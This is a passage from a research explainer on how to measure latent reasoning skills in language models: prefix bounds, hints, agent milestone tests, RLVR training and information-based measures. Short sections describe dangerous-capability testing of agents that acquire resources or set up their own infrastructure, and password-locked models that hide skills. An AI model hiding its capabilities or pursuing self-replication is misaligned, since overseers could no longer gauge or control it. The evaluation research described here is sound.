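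Some researchers instead put the partial solution in the prompt as a hint, and the model then writes its whole response. A forced prefix requires control over the start of the response, which anyone with the model's weights has. Commercial interfaces may not offer that control, and one that accepts only complete user messages can be used to give a hint but not to force a prefix.

### What a prefix shows about unaided success

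Every attempt longer than a given number of tokens begins with some prefix z of that length. Ignoring shorter attempts, the success probability is a sum over all such prefixes:

s(x) = Σ P(z | x) × s(x | z)

Here s(x | z) is the chance of reaching a correct answer after prefix z. No term is negative, so any one prefix gives a lower bound:

s(x) ≥ P(prefix | x) × s(x | prefix)

One pass of the model gives the prefix's probability, and a few dozen continuations give the success rate from that point. The bound doesn't apply to hints, because a hint changes the prompt and therefore every probability that follows.

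Suppose a model fails a problem 2,048 times. A 400-token reference solution opens with a sentence that introduces a clever substitution, and the model gives this sentence a probability of 1 in 100,000. The results might be:

| Part supplied | Probability of the prefix | Success after it | Lower bound on s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 6 in a million |
| First half | 9 × 10^−27 | 90% | 8 × 10^−27 |
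| Whole solution | 4 × 10^−44 | 100% | 4 × 10^−44 |

The opening sentence gives by far the best bound, because it includes the improbable step and leaves the rest of the wording to the model. At a success rate of six in a million, ordinary sampling would take about 170,000 attempts per success.

This pattern suggests that the model lacks the first idea rather than the ability to carry it out. The probability of 1 in 100,000 covers only one wording of the idea, but the 2,048 failures make it unlikely that the model often uses others. They put s(x) below about 0.15%, so if the model succeeds 60% of the time after any wording, it starts with the idea in at most about 0.24% of its attempts.

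### Reading the curve

An early jump in success, as in this example, usually means the problem depends on a step near the beginning. A gradual rise can mean the difficulty is spread over many steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 11% of unaided attempts, 33% after five supplied steps and 80% after nine. If success stays near zero until the prefix contains the answer, the model may only be copying it.

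Averages over many problems can hide these differences. Suppose ten problems each have one decisive step, which comes at a different point in each solution. Each problem's curve jumps from 0% to 100% at that step, but the average rises steadily. A tester should therefore plot the curve for each problem before concluding that difficulty accumulates gradually.

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) measured an average curve for Qwen3-1.7B on 147 competition problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions in separate steps, and they included some of these steps in the prompt as a hint. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

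| Share of steps supplied | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| 100% | 85.4% |

The first quarter of the solution helped most, so many of these problems seem to have an obstacle near the start. The last row mostly measures whether a model can read the answer, since a complete solution normally states it. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 11 of the 147 problems, so a model that copied every answer would have scored only about 93%.

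The 2.2% in the top row comes from a new batch of unaided attempts. This control is important because when researchers select problems the model has failed, they include some it failed through bad luck. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. When the model tried them again without help, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts and solved 7.4% of the problems within 16 attempts. A problem with a success probability of 0.57% yields 128 straight failures 48% of the time. Without a new unaided batch, a tester would credit the prefix with successes the model could have had without help.

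### Ten models given a stronger model's reasoning

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their guidability test, which gives a model correct reasoning to continue from, used problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. Five models had too few such problems in mathematics, so the mathematics test covered the other ten.

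Three stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, supplied the reasoning. The researchers kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its tokens and inserted them as a forced prefix at the start of the weaker model's own reasoning.

On problems that all ten models had found this hard, no model averaged more than 9.2% across the four prefix lengths. The best result at any length was 14.2%, from a 32-billion-parameter model given 80% of the reasoning. When each model had its own set of hard problems, average scores were higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, but many of those prefixes already contained the answer. In the table below, each cell gives the success rate, then the share of prefixes containing the answer. The R1 models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and ProRL started from R1-Qwen-1.5B.

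| Share supplied | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.6% / 7.7% | 20.8% / 5.4% | 14.2% / 3.8% |
| 40% | 23.1% / 17.2% | 29.6% / 15.7% | 19.7% / 6.1% |
| 60% | 33.2% / 31.3% | 40.0% / 27.6% | 24.9% / 12.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% / 46.2% | 49.7% / 34.8% | 31.2% / 22.6% |

R1-Qwen-1.5B's success rate rises steadily as the supplied prefix gets longer, and so does the share of prefixes that contain the answer. Each additional step might make the problem a little easier, but copying could produce almost the same curve. At 80%, more prefixes contained the answer than led to success, so the model must have failed to give some correct answers that were already in its context.

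The gap between the two percentages is the minimum share of attempts that succeeded without a visible answer. For R1-Llama-8B it is about 15 percentage points at 20%, which suggests that the model used the partial solution. But some of these successes might have happened without it. A problem that a model solves 20% of the time has a 50% chance of passing the filter of at most one success in eight, and Li and Goyal report no new unaided attempts. If such attempts had succeeded 10% of the time, the prefix would account for only about half of R1-Llama-8B's 20.8%.

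The low scores on the shared problems are easier to interpret. With 20% of the reasoning supplied, success rates ranged from 0.9% to 5.2%, so the prefixes added at most about five percentage points, regardless of the unaided rate. These problems are also an extreme sample, because each had to be hard for all ten models.

This selection also limits what the test can show about RLVR. Two of the ten models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, were trained from R1-Qwen-1.5B with RLVR. They averaged 4.1% and 3.4% on the shared problems, compared with 3.0% for R1-Qwen-1.5B. But the shared set would have excluded any problem that either model learned to solve reliably through RLVR, so the similar scores don't show that the training added nothing.

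### Forcing an immediate answer

In programming, the seven models tested averaged between 20.9% and 47.3% on their shared hard problems. To find out how much of this came from the supplied text, Li and Goyal inserted the marker that ends a model's reasoning immediately after the prefix. The model then had to answer without thinking any further. These are the results on each model's own set of hard problems:

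| Model | 20% supplied, reasoning continued | 20% supplied, answer forced | 80% supplied, reasoning continued | 80% supplied, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 29.4% | 10.4% | 70.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.9% | 16.8% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 27.4% | 17.5% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 27.0% | 18.9% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 17.4% | 14.5% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
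| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16.9% | 16.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

After an 80% prefix, further reasoning added at most 5.4 points, and for three models the forced answers were at least as good. Li and Goyal conclude that the models cannot genuinely continue the supplied reasoning. That fits the last three rows, but the top four models gained between 8 and 19 points from continuing after a 20% prefix. Part of that gain could again come from problems they would have solved with no prefix, since forcing an answer removes the model's own reasoning as well as its use of the prefix.

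A forced answer is still a useful control because it detects prefixes that make the answer obvious without stating it, which a search for the answer's text would miss. To measure how well a model continues a solution, a tester could keep only the prefixes after which forced answers fail, then compare the model's success rate from those prefixes with its success rate on new, unaided attempts at the same problems.

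### When inserted text disrupts a skill

A model may also fail after a forced prefix because the inserted text disrupts its reasoning. Li and Goyal tested this with problems that each of 15 models had solved in all eight attempts. They stopped each model partway through a correct attempt, added a short phrase like those models use to correct themselves, and then inserted part of the model's own reasoning about a different problem. They counted the model as having recovered if it still solved the original problem.

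AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores in the study, with an average of 82.6%, but it recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% in mathematics and recovered 98.4% of the time. A model can therefore use a skill reliably on its own but fail to use it after an interruption. A low score with a forced prefix is weak evidence that a skill is missing unless the tester knows how the model handles inserted text.

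Unfamiliar wording probably did not cause these failures, because the distracting text came from the model itself. Replacing it with other models' text changed little, with AM-Thinking-32B recovering 33.9% of the time. The position of the interruption mattered more. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time when the distraction came at the start and 90.5% when it came after 60% of the attempt. Models usually begin by restating the problem, and when the researchers kept that opening paragraph, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate at the start rose to 74.5%.

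Li and Goyal also checked whether text from the stronger models was disruptive in itself. On problems that a model could already solve every time, it still succeeded in at least 98% of attempts after receiving a stronger model's partial reasoning, so an unfamiliar source doesn't normally disrupt these models. But on an easy problem, a model can ignore the partial reasoning and solve the problem its own way, so this result doesn't show that it can build on an argument it could not have found.

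The recovery scores also make it harder to compare models before and after RLVR. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for R1-Qwen-1.5B. If a trained model does better than its base after a forced prefix, it may have learned more mathematics, or it may only be better at handling text it didn't write. Giving both models an irrelevant prefix of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

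### Restarting from the last valid step

Prefixes from the model's own failed attempts avoid the problem of another author's style. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such prefixes with R1-Qwen-1.5B on AMC and AIME problems. They split each attempt at its blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgments. The researchers then sampled several new continuations from the last valid segment before an error.

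More than 20% of the failed attempts had at least one continuation that reached the correct answer, so the valid part of those attempts had not led to a dead end. Over 85% of errors started in the first 30% of the text. Token entropy rose sharply where errors began, which suggests the model was choosing among several continuations there.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that many failures come from particular choices rather than missing knowledge. But their 20% figure is hard to assess because they don't compare it with new attempts from the problem statement. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight new attempts after a failure would include at least one success 34% of the time, without using anything from the failed attempt. To show that the valid part of a failed attempt helps, a tester has to draw equal numbers of continuations and new attempts on each problem. If both succeed 5%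 of the time, the valid part did not contain the difficult step.

A third batch of continuations could start just after the error. If the success rate is 30% from the last valid segment and 2% from just after the error, the error removed most of the model's remaining chance of success. If both rates are 2%, something else caused the low success rate, and the segment that the judge called invalid may have been harmless or already unavoidable.

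### Training from partial solutions

Given a partial solution, a model may solve problems it otherwise always fails, which gives RLVR successes to reward. This raises the question of whether the model can solve those problems without help after training.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains why training with partial solutions might help a model learn to solve whole problems. Suppose a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p. An unaided attempt succeeds with probability p^n, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten steps at 50% each. If training supplies the first nine steps, half the attempts succeed, and the model can learn the last step from frequent rewards. Training then supplies eight steps, then seven, until it supplies none, so the model searches for one new step at a time instead of all ten at once.

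Their method, AdaBack, supplies less of a problem's solution after the model does well on it and more after it does badly. They tested it on an artificial task with 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a freely chosen bit, then a check bit that depends on the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit. Random guessing gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 attempts on average. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for correct format. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 updates and also solved new inputs. This is good evidence that partial solutions can teach a procedure that the model practically never produced before, though each step of the task is much simpler and more uniform than a step in a mathematical argument.

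The gains on mathematics were smaller. The table lists a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracies on new problems. The last column is for pairs of GSM8K problems joined into longer ones.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Joined GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.0% | 63.7% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions, then reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 72.7% | 42.7% |
| AdaBack | 19.1% | 73.3% | 49.2% |
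| Fine-tuning on solutions, then AdaBack | 19.9% | 70.7% | 42.2% |

The two middle rows give the most informative comparison, since both kinds of training used the supplied solutions. AdaBack leads there by 0.6 to 6.5 points. It brought no gain on problems that ordinary reinforcement learning could master within a few hundred updates. Similarly, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried starting from partial solutions on GSM8K, with gains that Amani and colleagues call negligible. The paper suggested that harder problems with more steps might give better results.

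Qu and colleagues chose much harder problems. For each problem that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, they looked for the shortest beginning of a human-written solution that led to at least one success. They included this beginning as a hint in half of the training prompts and gave only the problem in the rest. After training, they tested the model without hints on the training problems and on HMMT 2025, a student competition.

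| Training | Training problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints (POPE) | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |

Success with hints carried over to unaided attempts, and the improvement on HMMT shows that the model had not simply memorised the answers to its training problems. But reinforcement learning without hints raised the share of training problems solved from 7.4% to 32.9%, and hints added less than ten percentage points to that. Ordinary training was therefore enough for the model to solve many of the problems that had looked impossible after 128 failed attempts.

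Another experiment suggests how the hints helped. When the instructions told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the supplied solution, it did better with hints during training but then solved fewer problems without them. Qu and colleagues think that restating and revisiting the hint brings the model to intermediate positions that it can also reach unaided. If so, the training rewards the model for writing some of the supplied ideas in its own words, and its later success without hints is weak evidence that the base model already had those ideas, because the hint may have taught them.

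Zhu and Han compared several such methods on 22 problems that were not in the training data and that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times. Before training, 0.6% of unaided attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 29.5% after training with AdaBack and 31.8% with their own method, which never gives the model more help after it has succeeded with less. Both methods used 128 training problems. Ordinary RLVR on 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty reached 23.9% without hints.

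The eight-point lead amounts to fewer than two of the 22 problems. The set may also be unusually easy. With eight attempts at each, the same ordinary RLVR run solved only about 24% of the 147 unsolved training problems, yet it solved nearly that share of the 22 new ones with single attempts.

The prefixes can also come from a model's own rare successes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts training from the beginnings of correct traces saved from earlier sampling or training. On hard problems, the final training reward was three times that of the strongest alternative, which first fine-tuned on the saved traces, and the gains transferred to new benchmarks. Prefixes the base model wrote itself are better for testing latent skill than a human solution because they bring in no outside ideas, but they are available only if the base model has succeeded at least once. The method also worked with traces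 from a different family of models, which can bring in outside ideas.

### Agents started at prepared milestones

Developers use a similar test for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. If an agent almost never completes the whole task, a tester can divide it into milestones, prepare the state the agent would have reached at each one, and start the agent there. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used this method to test for dangerous capabilities, such as an agent's ability to acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure.

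If the agent has to pass the milestones in order, its estimated chance of completing the task is the product of the chances at each one:

s = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

If a task has four milestones with success rates of 50%, 20%, 10% and 30%, the estimated success rate for the whole task is their product, 0.3%. A tester can estimate each milestone's rate from a few dozen runs, but would need more than 300 full runs, on average, to see one success.

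The product of the milestone success rates can be too low if success at one milestone makes success at the next more likely. Suppose an agent understands a tool in half of its runs. When it understands the tool, it passes each of four milestones 80% of the time, and otherwise it always fails. Separate tests give 40% for each milestone and a product of 2.6%. But an agent that understands the tool at the start of a complete run still understands it later, so the true rate is half of 0.8^4, or about 20%.

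*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. In a safety test, understating this rate is more dangerous than overstating it.

### Counting expert help in bits

Phuong and colleagues also measured, in bits, how much help experts gave to agents. Choosing one of N options provides at most log₂ N bits, so an expert who picks the best of eight proposed actions gives up to 3 bits of help, and four such choices give up to 12. An agent that always succeeds with this help must succeed unaided at least once in 4,096 (2^12) attempts on average, provided it proposes its actions independently and would otherwise pick one at random.

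This bound can be very loose, like the bound from a forced prefix. If four of the eight proposed actions would have worked equally well at each choice, one bit of help per choice would have been enough, and the unaided success rate would be 1 in 16.

If the expert writes text instead of choosing, the tester can use the negative log-probability of that text under the model, divided by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. The opening sentence, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, comes to 16.6 bits. This measure also counts the wording, so a 50-token message at 0.5 nats per token comes to 36 bits even if it only tells the agent which of two files to edit. Offering the agent a choice between the two files would show that it needed only one bit.

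### How much forty failures rule out

Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini models ten times from each of a task's four milestones, and every unaided run failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what these forty failures would imply about an agent that can keep trying.

The calculation sets the same kind of upper limit as a run of failures on a single problem, here at 97.5% confidence. If the success rate is the same at every milestone:

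(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p is about 8.8%

The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. How this affects repeated attempts (each being one try at one milestone) depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In 169 attempts, such a run could start at any of the first 166, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166/16,600, or about 1%. A more precise, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185 attempts.

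If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. With a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a 1% risk limit for 169 attempts if each attempt starts afresh, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A model that starts each mathematics solution afresh loses all its progress when it fails, but an agent that saves files and notes may keep almost all of it.

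Both limits assume that the agent's chance of success at each milestone, whatever has happened so far, is no higher than it was from the prepared state. The milestone test doesn't check this. An agent that reaches a milestone on its own may have read error messages, written notes or learned how a tool works, none of which the prepared state includes. It may also improve from one attempt to the next, or find a route that skips a milestone.

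If the agent sometimes reaches a milestone unaided, a tester can save those states and compare how often the agent succeeds from them and from the prepared states. In the forty failures, there were no such states to save because neither model passed even the first milestone.

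## Checking the measures against what training later achieves

A model may assign a high likelihood to a correct solution, or finish it after a hint, without having the latent skill these results suggest. To check a measure, a researcher can compute it, train the model further, and see whether the measure predicted which skills appeared and how much training they took. A researcher can also control which skills a model is trained on beforehand, and see whether the measure distinguishes those skills from others.

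A measure could predict the results of further training well and still be a poor test of latent skill, because training may either bring out a skill the model already had or teach it a new one.

### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before RLVR, and many then pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be a mistake. In one comparison on MATH-500, a model fine-tuned on varied examples scored about 5 points lower than one fine-tuned repeatedly on a smaller set, but about 6 points higher after both went through RLVR.

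They tested two other predictors on checkpoints of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct. One was the loss on held-out reasoning examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. The other was pass@64, which they estimated from 256 attempts per problem. In some experiments they varied the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of passes through them. In others they chose the shortest examples, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. They ran RLVR at least four times for each recipe and took the best score, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. A single run took up to five days, and the project used more than a million GPU-hours.

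The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a predictor puts the checkpoints in the same order as their scores after RLVR.

| What varied | Model | Checkpoints | Accuracy before RLVR | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 17 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
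| Choice of examples | Mistral | 12 | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Both predictors beat accuracy wherever they applied. The last two rows have no entries for loss because each set of examples had its own held-out set, and losses on different texts are not comparable.

The advantage was less consistent when Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues predicted the actual scores. In the experiments that varied the number of examples and passes, they fitted a line to half the checkpoints and used it to predict the other half. For Llama, R² was 0.88 with either new predictor and 0.64 with accuracy. For Mistral, it was 0.79 with the loss, 0.57 with pass@64 and 0.29 with accuracy. However, each of these tests used only five checkpoints, and the results varied widely depending on which five were chosen.

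The rank correlations were also calculated from few checkpoints. The Llama figures for the choice of examples are averages over three groups with different training budgets, so each group probably had about six checkpoints. With six, a ranking that is perfect except for one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. The correlations also leave out a third model, Qwen3-4B, whose scores after RLVR hardly depended on how much its accuracy had improved during fine-tuning.

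These results help a developer choose among checkpoints, but they don't show whether a model has a particular skill. Suppose checkpoint A solves 60% of a benchmark within 64 attempts and checkpoint B solves 50%. A will probably score higher after RLVR, but its pass@64 doesn't indicate which of the remaining 40% it will learn to solve. The held-out loss is also an average over many texts, like the summary of reference probabilities in the scaling law for Pythia models. Pass@64 and held-out loss could predict scores after RLVR just as well even if the trained model never solved a problem that the checkpoint had failed 64 times.

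### Learning without any observed success

Prediction is hardest for problems the model never solved before training, because pass@k is zero for all of them. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such problems from Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the game and asked a model to write programs in it. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program had to accept tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

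Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles within 128 attempts each. Ordinary RLVR on 742 training puzzles made no progress, because the reward was 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its programs passed. With this denser reward, the programs improved at first, but the improvement levelled off after about 100 updates, with almost none of them fully correct.

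They then trained the resulting model in a second stage with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more updates, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then that share rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a pattern known as grokking. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so the plateau alone took about 346,000 attempts.

RLVR taught the skill even though the base model had failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Those failures also don't show that the base model lacked the skill before RLVR. If all 12,800 attempts were independent, its average success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,300, the 95% upper limit.

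The base model may also have learned more of the method than its failures suggest. Recognising a fixed pattern by moving through a series of states is a standard programming technique, and Sun and colleagues compare the game to building machines that work this way. They argue that the puzzles still need unusual strategies, because the language has only two kinds of instruction. Testing the base model on the same puzzles in Python would help show whether training taught it the method or only how to express the method in an unfamiliar language.

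The denser reward did not work on PREPEND, a harder family. The share of test cases passed rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. A partial reward can rise for reasons that have little to do with the skill. For example, if half the test tapes contain the pattern, a program that accepts every tape passes half the tests.

Practice on related puzzles could replace the denser reward. After training on basic puzzles, the model practised either REGEX puzzles, which also involve matching patterns, or COMPR puzzles, which treat the tape as a number and compare it with another. It mastered HAS after practising REGEX but not after practising COMPR, although the two families were about equally difficult. How hard a skill is to learn therefore depends on what else the model has practised, and a measure taken before any of this practice could not have predicted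 both outcomes.

Sun and colleagues judged the base model by its pass rates, so their main results don't show whether another measure would have predicted that HAS was learnable and PREPEND was not. A follow-up could compare how likely the base model is to produce correct programs and similar programs containing one error, for both families. If the correct programs were more likely only for HAS, that would be some evidence that the comparison can detect a learnable skill that sampling misses, though two families are too few to establish it.

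### Combining skills the model already has

RLVR might also produce new skills by teaching a model to combine old ones. If f doubles a number and g adds three, a model may compute each reliably and still fail at f(g(x)), where it has to apply f to the result of g.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. The models first learned the individual skills through fine-tuning. RLVR then substantially improved success on chains of three to five parts if the fine-tuning data also included two-part chains, but brought no improvement otherwise. The paper describes this result as in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, which it credits with showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

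The starting models in the two papers may have differed in how often they already combined skills, even if both did so too rarely for sampling to detect. Computing the likelihood of correct chains under each starting model could reveal this difference, although the results would still depend on how the chains are worded.

Results also differ by subject. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving container, using only the all-or-nothing reward. The model then solved 60–70% of problems with certain combinations it had not trained on, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost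 no problems involving special cases such as perfectly periodic motion. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can merge separate modules, while mathematics may require a new line of reasoning.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second uses the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RLVR, and the one with 14 billion scored 80%, compared with 70%. Models with ordinary training could already solve many of the chains, so these large gains show that the training improved an existing skill, not that it created a missing one.

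How hard a combination is to learn depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The paper represents each expression as a tree and tracks which shapes the model masters. The model learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. Among trees of the same depth, it stayed unreliable on those with most of their steps on the right. A measure that counted only steps would miss this difference.

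*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising individual skills may not be enough for a model to do tasks that combine them, whereas practice on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills. So a model that fails a combined task after practising the parts may have needed a different kind of practice rather than more of the same.

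### Models with a known history

For most models, nobody knows exactly which skills the initial training data covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) removes this uncertainty by controlling the initial training, a later stage called mid-training, and RLVR. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by RLVR did 10.8% better than RLVR alone on hard problems unlike those in the training data. Reasoning carried over to rare contexts only if the initial training data included at least a little material from them.

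This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the earlier training themselves. Still, the training history is a useful but imperfect check on a measure, because a model may be trained on examples of a skill without learning it, or may learn the skill from related examples.

Researchers can also hide a skill deliberately. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, then tested whether fine-tuning could bring those abilities out. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) used models with hidden skills to compare several elicitation methods. The tester can confirm that the skill exists by entering the password, which is impossible with an ordinary latent skill.

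Password-locked models would be a hard test for likelihood measures. If the locking teaches a model to prefer wrong answers when the password is missing, a correct solution will have a low log-probability even though the model still has the skill, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the skill is absent. However, a deliberately hidden skill may differ from one that a model has only half learned, so a method that unlocks the first may fail on the second.

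### How many parameters or bits it takes

A skill the model already has should need little training to bring out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured this by training a small number of randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed.

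The smaller numbers are strong evidence that the model already had most of the necessary machinery. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Anything that doesn't fit in that space must come from the frozen parameters. The argument is weaker for the larger numbers, because 10,000 parameters can hold 20 kilobytes, enough for a short program.

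The gap may also reflect more than skill. An untuned model may fail because it gives the answer in the wrong form, and tuning a few parameters might fix that. The 50% is the upper end of the results, so other tasks or models presumably gained less.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits of training information instead of parameters. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss on the correct label (the answer to be predicted). The losses from the first pass through the data are then added up, and the tester subtracts what the final model would lose on the same number of new examples:

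EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − n × (final model's average loss on new examples)

EDL stands for excess description length, and n is the number of training examples. The sum is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who starts with the same model and updates it in the same way. Subtracting the final loss removes the part the model still can't predict after training. The remainder is the information the model learned and can use on new examples.

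Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per label. Model A has the skill, and its loss drops to 0.2 once ten examples have made the task clear. Model B lacks the skill, and its loss falls steadily to 0.2 over 1,000 examples.

| Training examples | EDL of A, total | EDL of A, per example | EDL of B, total | EDL of B, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 bits | 2.8 | 0.15 bits | 0.015 |
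| 100 | 28 bits | 0.28 | 14 bits | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 28 bits | 0.028 | 1,401 bits | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 28 bits | 0.0028 | 1,401 bits | 0.14 |

Once both have learned the task, B has absorbed 50 times as much information as A. After ten examples, though, B has the lower total because it has hardly learned anything, so a low total means little on its own. Donoway and colleagues also look at how the information absorbed per example changes during training. It falls from the start when training elicits a skill, but may rise at first when training teaches one.

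The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports these patterns in several families of models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of a model's best performance. In the most direct test, Donoway and colleagues first trained a model to multiply in another notation. They report that this made the later task look like elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to almost zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn.

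### Why a small number of bits may mislead

Teaching a simple new skill can take fewer bits than eliciting a complicated latent one. For example, a model that has never had to add 7 to every answer could learn the rule from two or three examples. EDL measures how much the model gained from the data, which depends on both the task's complexity and what the model already knew. A fair test would compare two models with different training histories on the same task, as the multiplication experiment did.

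EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate made model A take 100 examples instead of ten to recognise the task, its EDL would rise from 28 to 280 bits, even though it started with the same skill. Donoway and colleagues accept this and recommend keeping the training method fixed in comparisons. They also recommend scoring only the answer tokens, because a model learns the required format quickly, and this can obscure the slower learning of the skill.

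A yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule governs a task, as they argue, but only if the label is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing a "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. This happens only once in 1,024 times, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average, and no yes-or-no label can average more than one bit.

The thresholds per parameter are also hard to interpret. When researchers train only a small set of added parameters, performance falls behind full fine-tuning once each parameter has to absorb too much information. Donoway and colleagues put this point at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. If storage capacity alone set the limit, it should be similar for both. They leave the reason for the difference open, so for now any test based on the threshold relies on an observed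 pattern whose cause is unknown.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes an earlier, related method, which measures how many bits it takes to send labels to someone who has a model's internal representations. A probe gets a worse score if it needs many labels before it predicts well, which helps with the problem that a probe may have learned the task itself.

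EDL's main limitation for the dispute over RLVR is that it covers only supervised fine-tuning, where every example has a correct label. RLVR rewards the model's own attempts, so the definition doesn't apply directly. A tester could fine-tune the base model on correct traces from the RLVR model and calculate EDL from that training. But the result would partly reflect how much the base model had to learn about the RLVR model's style, and it would measure how easily the base model learns from examples rather than from rewards.

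### A small validation study

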